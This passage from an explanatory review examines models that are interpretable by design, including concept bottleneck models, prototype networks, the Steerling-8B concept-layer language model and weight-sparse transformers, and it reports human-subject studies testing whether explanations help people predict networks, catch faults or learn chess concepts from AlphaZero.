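None of these approaches fully explains what a match with a prototype means. A set of yellow wing patches may still leave a person unsure whether the network responds to the colour, the feathers or the shape, and LucidPPN doesn't separate shape from texture. Reducing the number of prototypes has a drawback, because a larger set can contain more meaningful ones. Other researchers let people remove prototypes that show irrelevant background. This works only if each prototype represents one thing, since a prototype that combines a wing with the branch behind it is hard to judge. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that prototype models are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation.

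### Old complaints about the new models

Building concepts or prototypes into a model answers one complaint about post-hoc explanations, which is that a probe can find information the network never uses. A CBM without a side channel has to calculate its answer from the concept scores, and ProtoPNet has to use the similarities. Anyone can change one of these values and see the effect.

A concept unit's name can be misleading because the unit, like a CAV, can learn whatever separates the labelled examples, including a background or a correlated concept. Almudévar and colleagues' results on MPI3D resemble the earlier finding that post-hoc CBMs can classify accurately with random concepts. In both cases, high accuracy is not evidence that the names are right. The MPI3D model meets Guide Labs' nativeness condition but not their interpretation condition.

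Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) also depend on context, though less than an ordinary network does. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds between species for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the CBMs 48–50%. Species that share a concept had different backgrounds in training, so the background was a less reliable clue to the concept than to the species. The CBMs' concept error was still about 7%, compared with about 3% on the original photographs.

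Prototype networks also use heat maps. To show which part of a photograph matched a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. But the activations in one cell can depend on pixels well outside that box, because each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions. Elhadri and colleagues report that the displayed region and the prototype can be misaligned in medical images.

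Even an accurately placed box doesn't explain why the network rates two patches as similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore applies a separate explanation method to ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. Users can understand the weighted sum without this method, but to understand the comparison between patches they again depend on a post-hoc explanation, which may be unfaithful.

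## Language models trained to be interpretable

Koh and colleagues' bird classifier needed a list of 112 attributes. People use language models for nearly any subject, so a language model with a concept bottleneck needs a far longer list and a huge amount of text labelled with those concepts. Guide Labs, which proposed the five-condition definition of interpretability, built the list and the labelled dataset and used them to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It released the model in February 2026 and described it fully in June, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

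### Labelling the training text

Nobody could label 1.5 trillion tokens by hand, so the researchers automated the work:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each roughly a paragraph long.
2. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged each chunk with 10–15 short phrases about its topic, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags.
3. They sorted the tags into 80,000 groups with k-means and discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups. Mistral Small named the rest, and near-duplicates were merged. Tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in one concept.
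4. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

The final list has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone and a few dozen describe references to demographic groups.

Many of the labels fit their text loosely. Mistral Small rated them from 1 (concept absent) to 5 (central to the text), with 2 meaning a weak or surface-level connection and 3 meaning that the concept is moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller model's predictions, which supplied the labels for Steerling-8B, averaged 2.94 on new text. The researchers counted even a 2 as a success. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

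Mistral Small had also generated the tags and the concept names, so as a judge it may have missed its own mistakes. Those mistakes probably follow patterns, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that such label errors damage a concept layer much more than random ones.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

The researchers also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most typical of chunks with that label. They ranked words by lift, which is a word's frequency in those chunks divided by its frequency in all text. If "verdict" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about trials and 0.01% of words overall, its lift is 20.

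Nine annotators, who saw only these lists, named each one and rated how clearly it formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of 303 responses, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent or noisy list in 17%.

Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1–5 |
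|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

The low scores for the wrong names show that the annotators weren't approving every plausible name. Mistral Small's lead over people is harder to interpret, partly because the model had named each concept from 50–100 tags, while the annotators had only the word list. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and the researchers acknowledge that some lists required expertise the annotators may have lacked.

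The study supports the names of a small sample of concepts. It can't show that Steerling-8B's own variables match those names, because the names and word lists come from the labelled text, not from the model. To test the match, the researchers asked Mistral Small to rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes in the finished model fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, between "partially represent the concept" and "mostly represent" it.

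### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, some tokens in a text are replaced by a mask, and the model learns to predict them. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in, beginning with the one it can predict most confidently.

For each position, the model's 32 layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. An ordinary language model scores each possible token by a weighted sum of these numbers. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

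*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Two small networks take *h* as input and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each concept's activation by that concept's direction, which is learned in training. The known part is the sum of the results for the 33,732 labelled concepts. The unknown part comes from another 101,196 unlabelled concepts, and the residual is whatever remains.

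Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the weights for the token "court" are (1, 2). The score for "court" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

| Part | Activation × direction | Result | Contribution to "court" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal language" (known) | 0.8 × (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (2, −0.4) | (1, −0.2) | 0.6 |
| Residual | | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| Total | | (2, 1) | 4.0 |

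The sum is exact because the score is a weighted sum of *h*, and the three parts add up to *h*.

But the sum would be exact for any concepts, because the residual makes up the difference. Suppose we replaced "legal language" with a concept named "cookery" that has the same activation and an arbitrary direction, (−1, 3). Cookery would contribute 4.0, the residual would become (1.8, −1.2) and contribute −0.6, and the total would still be 4.0. The explanation would then attribute the word "court" to cookery.

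*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a stricter design without a residual, in which only the concepts reached the output. In the released version, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the exact sum is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Whether they are meaningful depends on how training shapes them.

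### Training the concepts to matter

The model is trained both to predict tokens and to match the known concepts to their labels. Each label covers a whole chunk, so training combines a concept's activations across the chunk into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One high activation anywhere in the chunk makes this probability high, so the model doesn't learn from the labels which word expresses the concept.

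Training also pushes the unknown concepts to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out, penalises overlap between the two groups, and randomly drops some of the residual so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

To limit concept leakage, the researchers also replaced the predicted activations with the true labels, always at first and later half the time. When they phased this out completely in a small trial, the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they didn't. They still phased it out in the last stage of training the full model, because no labels are available when the model is in use, and the match held up.

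Leakage is still possible. For example, the activation for "legal language" could also carry information about whether a text is British or American, and none of the four interpretability measures in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* would necessarily detect this. The overlap penalty applies only to linear relationships between the known and unknown parts, and Mahinpei and colleagues showed that uncorrelated concept scores can still contain information about each other.

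### How much the named concepts explain

The researchers measure the fraction of each score that comes from concepts. They take the absolute contributions of the known part, the unknown part and the residual, and divide the sum of the first two by the sum of all three. In the "court" example, this gives (2.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75. Steerling-8B averages 0.876.

That figure combines known and unknown concepts, and the researchers don't report the known share separately. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also gives only a combined figure, of over 84%. A model whose known concepts contributed 10% and whose unknown concepts contributed 78% would score about as well as one with the proportions reversed. The unknown share could well be large, since the unknown concepts are trained to capture everything the labels miss.

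The measure also doesn't show whether the concept names are accurate. If "cookery" replaces "legal language" in the example, the score is (4.0 + 0.6)/(4.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.88, which is higher than with the sensible concept.

People can try to name the unknown concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) does this by listing the tokens each one promotes most. It describes concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken text encoding. Most unknown concepts scored around 0.20–0.30 on an automatic measure of coherence, and most known ones around 0.35–0.45, but a language model rated both groups about equally clear. The model does use the unknown concepts in its sum, but their names are guesses made after training, as with a sparse autoencoder.

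The researchers kept the residual because training without it made the model worse. In a trial of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing among the four endings would give 25%, so training without the residual removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier report by Ismail and colleagues, who described the design without a residual and found that a concept layer barely affected accuracy.

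Removing the residual from the finished model did much less damage. Guide Labs found only a small effect on several benchmarks, perhaps because the model had already been trained with parts of the residual missing. Someone who wanted every score to come from concepts could therefore switch the residual off and lose little performance on those tests, but many of the concepts would still be unknown ones.

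### What interpretability costs

To measure how much the concept layer alone worsens performance, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it. These included both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token, with about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each compute budget, the researchers estimated the lowest loss a model of any size could reach.

According to the fitted curves, ten times more compute reduces the loss of ordinary next-token models by 13%, and of those with the concept layer by 15%. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. These figures suggest that the gap between models with and without the layer shrinks as compute grows, although the company's summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes parallel lines with a small constant gap. The researchers think the faster improvement is partly an artefact,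 because the concept list is the same for every model and its share of the parameters falls as the backbone grows, from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

Either way, the experiments show no sign that the penalty from the concept layer grows with model size. But they cover a narrower range of compute than the claimed "three orders of magnitude". The budgets for the small models range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The claim holds only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times more compute than the largest of those budgets. Steerling-8B has no matching model without a concept layer, so the penalty at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

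The extrapolation predicted Steerling-8B's own loss reasonably well. The researchers' preferred formula, fitted to the small models, predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. This means the model gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability, on average, than predicted. A simpler formula predicted 2.25.

The comparison also leaves out the compute used for labelling. Running a labelling model with 0.6 billion parameters over 1.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, or only 2–3% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B, and later models can reuse the labels.

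The researchers also report that all four of their measures of interpretability improved with compute: how well the model detects concepts, how little the known and unknown parts overlap, how much the concepts contribute, and how well they match their names. However, whether the overlap in Steerling-8B was lower than expected depends on the formula used to forecast it. The actual value was 1.55, which is below the 2.16 predicted by one formula but well above the 0.62 predicted by another that fitted the small models more closely. Ismail and colleagues had used different measures and found that concept detection stayed flat as models grew.

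### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, all trained on at least twice as much compute. The second column of scores leaves out GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2% | 54.0% |
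| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3% | 54.6% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0% | 61.9% |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and comes last when that test is excluded. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during mid-training, a shorter second stage of training for which the researchers added more mathematics and code. LLaMA2 scored 13.1% on the same test.

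LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B because both are diffusion models, and it scored ten points higher with about twice the compute. The gap was wider after both models had been trained to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and LLaDA 54.7% on a different set of six benchmarks.

The concept layer may not be responsible for much of this. The researchers found that they had masked too many tokens late in the first stage of training, and the model lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models were also trained on different data, and developers reported most of the scores for their own models. Comparing the small models with and without concepts gives better evidence of how interpretability affects performance, though these models are further from the size people would want to use.

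### Steering the model through its concepts

If the model relies on a concept, strengthening that concept should change what it writes. The researchers tested this with 72 random concepts, adding each concept's direction to the hidden state in several layers while the model continued a fixed opening. A language model scored the continuations from 0 to 2 on both how strongly they expressed the concept and how well they read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

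| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text read much worse. About a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered. They concluded that the model had never encountered such changes in training and could not respond to them. These interventions failed the validity condition in the company's own definition.

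Mid-training therefore included four short phases of practice in responding to steering, which made up about 1% of its tokens. The researchers added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed that concept, and trained the model to activate the concept and favour its typical words. In a smaller trial, mid-training raised the combined score from 1.020 to 1.088 without this practice and to 1.189 with it. The practice hardly changed benchmark scores.

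The finished model's combined score of 1.148 is still no better than that of prompting, which the researchers tested only on the earlier version. They also don't give a new count of the concepts that fail to activate. Because the practice rewarded typical words directly, successful steering is weaker evidence that the concepts had the same effect in ordinary writing.

Turning a concept down can also have side effects. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing" from the token scores, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose because their weights pointed the opposite way. The researchers solved this by subtracting only from tokens that the concept would have promoted.

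### The layers before the sum

The exact sum covers only what happens after the 32 layers, so it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the activations. Suppose the model answers an arithmetic problem. It does the calculation within those layers, so the explanation might list "arithmetic" and "numbers" among the main concepts whether the model gives the correct answer, "7", or a wrong one, "8".

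This also limits what the sum can predict about steering. If someone changes an activation in the final step, the sum gives the exact effect on the scores. But the steering tests changed the hidden state in earlier layers, and those changes passed through more layers, which the explanation has no formula for.

Steerling-8B has a separate method for tracing an output to the words in the prompt. The method moves each word's representation in small steps from the mask to the real word and averages the gradients along the way. The mask is a better starting point than an arbitrary blank because the model learned in training to treat it as a missing word. The steps in between are blends of the mask and the real word, which the model never saw in training, although the researchers say the whole path stays within what it saw.

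A third method finds training texts that resemble an output. The researchers say this resemblance doesn't show that those texts caused the output.

Even an explanation of just the final step is long. After mid-training, up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each token, so an answer of 300 tokens can involve 48,000 contributions. Adding them up over a chunk gives a shorter list but no longer shows which token each concept affected.

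### Making the computation itself sparse

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the layers readable instead. In an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each unit combines many inputs, and a single weight can affect many unrelated behaviours. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. If a unit has 4,000 possible inputs but only five non-zero weights, a person can try to work out what each of the five does.

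To test whether this helps, the researchers looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network that can perform a task without the rest. They took sparse and ordinary models with similar loss and removed as much as they could from each. The circuits left in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average across a set of simple tasks.

They also ran the opposite test, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task dropped severely. The first test shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task and the second shows that it is necessary, so together they are good evidence of faithfulness. An exact sum over concepts provides neither kind of evidence, because it doesn't test which parts of the earlier computation matter.

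The parts of a circuit aren't labelled, so people still have to work out what they represent. The tasks were also simple. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, but a circuit for a complicated behaviour might then be too large to understand.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined whether single weights can be interpreted. It tested a sparse model trained on computer code, a pair of models trained on simple stories (one sparse, one ordinary), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed the paper's two checks for having an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models.

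The paper also points out that weights set to zero are trivial to explain, which makes the overall share of explainable weights even larger. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and people can explain half of the rest, the overall share is 99.5%, even though half of the nonzero weights remain unexplained.

A sparse model has to be larger, or train for longer, to reach the same loss as a dense one. The 16-fold figure doesn't show how much larger or how much longer, because it compares models with equal loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* says only that weight-sparse models retain "some" language modelling capability.

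The OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two at each stage. They trained for good text predictions even when some layers came from one model and some from the other. If this works well enough, people could study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. But the sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation, and researchers would have to check that the two models reach their outputs in the same way.

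### How far these models are from the strongest ones

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than the sparse models. It is also larger than other language models with interpretable parts, such as PRISM, a 2026 design that builds each prediction from prototypes tied to training texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* estimates that the same concept layer would make up less than 1% of the parameters in a model the size of the largest current ones, so the layer's size is unlikely to be an obstacle at that scale.

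However, Steerling-8B is far less capable than the strongest current models. Guide Labs compares it with small open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and several of those beat it. The company mentions that language models now solve open problems in mathematics, but the version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions solves only 49.2% of the school-level problems in GSM8K and 10.4% of the harder ones in a benchmark called Math. Anyone who needs the abilities of the strongest current models therefore has to use one without a built-in concept layer and explain it afterwards.

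## What people learn from each kind of explanation

An explanation can be stable and faithful without anyone learning from it, so researchers also have to test explanations on people. For example, if participants study explanations of a network that labels photographs of animals, researchers can measure several things that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Typical question or task | How it can mislead |
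|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which explanation do you like best? | People may like an explanation that is false or that they can't use. |
| Trust | Would you recommend this network? | Trust should fall if the network is bad, so more trust isn't always better. |
| Predicting the output | Which label will the network give this photograph? | People may answer from their own knowledge of animals. |
| Catching errors | Is this label wrong, or does the network rely on something irrelevant? | People who distrust every network will catch every bad one. |
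| Better decisions | How many animals do people identify correctly with the network's help? | The network's label may help, while its explanation adds nothing. |
| Lasting knowledge | Can people still predict the network or catch its errors later, without the explanation? | Practice alone may produce the improvement. |

### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people preferred concept explanations to heat maps and example images because concepts resemble the way people reason. They ran an experiment to find out how well people can use concept explanations, with 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

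The explanations were weighted sums of concepts. For example, a bed added 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa subtracted 1.3. Participants looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see. The web page used their ticks to calculate scores for four possible classes, and participants said which class they thought the network had chosen. Different groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

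| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give the correct class 25% of the time, so all four groups did much better than chance. But the concepts gave little or no advantage over example images, which took less time. Individual results varied so much that the difference of 4.8 percentage points between 8 concepts and example images has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

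For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' ticks gave the highest score to the class the network had chosen, not the participants' own guesses. The researchers had selected photographs for which a perfect set of ticks always leads to that class, so every error came from missing a concept or seeing one that wasn't there. The experiment therefore tests whether people can recognise the concepts in an explanation, which they must do before they can learn anything about the network from it.

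The researchers then asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and showed them how often each kind gave the network's answer. Most people (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32, a limit that reflects what people said they wanted. However, recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, the share of correct classes hardly changed between 8 and 32, and nobody had to use an explanation with 64. The researchers note that developers looking for faults in a network might accept longer explanations than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

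The result also matters for models that are interpretable by design, because many of them explain an output as a weighted sum of concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier used 112 concepts, and Steerling-8B can use 160 for a single token.

### Predicting a network without the explanation

In that experiment, people could see the explanation while they answered. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues removed it before the test. They argue that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output for new images. A visible explanation might give the answer away, as a heat map would if its colour depended on the predicted label.

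They recruited 1,150 people from Mechanical Turk and tested heat maps on three tasks. In each task, a participant studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They did this three times, so they saw 15 training images in all. Some participants saw heat maps during training and others saw only the predictions. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the network. The researchers define the usefulness of an explanation after *K* training images as

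Utility(*K*) = accuracy of people who trained with explanations / accuracy of people who trained without them

If people predict the network correctly 75% of the time with explanations and 60% without, the utility is 1.25.

The first task used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The network had misclassified half of the images, so knowing about dogs didn't help. In the second task, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests for three of the six kinds of heat map.

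| Training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Heat maps helped with the first two tasks. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves. For leaves, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of an image, raised it by about 10 points. Unrelated maps didn't help, so the improvement came from more than having something extra to look at. For foxes, none of the six methods helped.

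Colin and colleagues then checked whether more faithful heat maps were more useful. They measured faithfulness by removing the pixels a map rated as important and recording how far the network's score fell. The methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful in the two tasks where heat maps helped. This result doesn't show that false explanations teach people more, because the comparison involves only six methods and critics have argued that the faithfulness score favours methods that remove pixels in the same way as the test. But the result does support measuring faithfulness and understanding separately.

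The researchers suspect that heat maps failed for foxes because the two species have similar features in the same places. A map can show that the ears matter but not whether the network responds to their width or their pointed tips. Across all three tasks, heat maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes.

A concept explanation could supply the missing information by naming "pointed ears". But Colin and colleagues also describe a study in which participants had to identify which features biased a network's predictions on artificial images. Neither concept explanations nor explanations that show how an image would have to change to get a different label made participants more accurate than those who had no explanation.

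### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

Developers often want explanations to help them discover that a network relies on something it shouldn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network that grades arthritis from x-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

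To test such cases, they trained networks with known faults. They added an irrelevant cue (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. They then added the cue to images that each network had put in other classes, and counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of those images moved into the class trained with the cue. In a sound network, fewer than 10% moved.

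The researchers first compared the explanations without involving people. One network estimated the maturity of children's bones from x-rays of the hand. TCAV revealed the flawed network's reliance on the tag when the researchers tested for it. When they tested only the six bones and joints that radiologists examine, the scores of the flawed and sound networks did not differ significantly. With so few concepts, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference. But TCAV is limited regardless of that result, because an engineer who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to test for it. TCAV also struggled to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

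Heat maps need no list of concepts, but they often highlighted the tag in networks that didn't rely on it. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag therefore couldn't conclude that the network was flawed.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge networks that classified dogs by breed. They told only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings. "Training images" means that participants saw the training images that most influenced a prediction.

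| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores gave the flawed network a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations reliably exposes a fault that the user doesn't already suspect.

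The explanations may have affected even people who knew nothing of the cues. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, these participants rated the flawed network one point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated both at 4. With TCAV, the gap was the same for participants who had been warned. The warning lowered the ratings of both networks and brought the flawed one below 3, so some of the apparent success in catching the fault may have come from general suspicion. A difference of one point is also hard to interpret, because warned participants who saw no explanation rated the flawed network one point higher than the sound one.

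Making it easier to test many concepts might help. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE, which finds candidate concepts by cutting up images, to be able to find a tag but not a blur. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, proposes TextCAVs, which use a written description of a concept instead of labelled example images. An engineer can then test a long list of words with little effort, though someone still has to think of the right word or recognise it in the list. Nicolson used the method to look for faults in a network that classifies chest x-rays.

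### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted people to learn about the world from a network, rather than about the network itself as in the experiments so far. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and the researchers looked in the network for chess ideas that human players don't have.

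They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker sequences from the same search. They then looked for a direction *v* in a layer's activations that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*. Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ₜ for those after *t* moves of a weaker one. The preferred plan therefore has at least as much of the concept at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero.

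The result is a direction in activation space, like a CAV, but nobody has to supply examples of the concept in advance. The concept also has no name. To show it to people, the researchers collected other positions whose best plans satisfied the same inequalities.

Most of the directions were useless for teaching, and the researchers removed them in two steps:

1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
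2. They checked whether a direction was easier to reconstruct from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. They kept only directions for which this was true, which eliminated another 27.1% of the remainder.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied 13 of the surviving concepts. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts without help. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to.

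| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

"Correct" means that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. All four grandmasters improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

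In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that usually loses the game. The grandmaster's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

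The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the numbers of concepts that improved and worsened imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice that, but the result would be much less robust to errors in the assumptions, such as that the puzzles in the two phases were equally hard.

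The more serious problem is that no grandmaster practised without the concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned in the second phase to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. The researchers could have checked by repeating a comparison they had made with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. If another group of grandmasters had studied random positions, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the concepts contributed.

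The grandmasters studied examples, as chess players normally do, and never received an explanation in words. The researchers admit that even they can't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The experiment suggests that experts can learn to use something from a network without being able to name it. It provides little evidence about less skilled people, who the researchers think may need other ways of teaching. They call the study a proof of concept because it was small.

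### Seeing how a simple model works

The argument for interpretable models rests on the assumption that people benefit from seeing how a model reaches its output. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of flats using a linear model, a weighted sum of features such as the number of bathrooms. The researchers varied the number of features and whether participants saw the weights or only the predicted price. The models gave nearly the same predictions in every condition, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they could see.

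People who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes.

A model that adds a fixed amount for every bathroom will greatly overprice a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, and anyone who can see the weights has enough information to work out why. The researchers suggest that seeing the weights overloaded people and distracted them from how odd the flat was. Adebayo and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that people find it hard to debug even a linear model from its weights.

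These results count against assuming that people who have a faithful account of a model's calculation will make better decisions or catch more errors. They are consistent with Rudin's claim that an interpretable model gives such an account, since everyone who saw the weights had one. The same display made people better at predicting the model and worse at noticing when it was wrong, so one measure can't replace the others.

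### Judging models that compare examples

Explanations from prototype networks take more work to read than a short sum, because people have to judge whether two image patches are really alike. The HIVE study (2022), whose design Ramaswamy and colleagues adapted for their own experiment, tested heat maps and explanations from prototype networks, including ProtoPNet. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one.

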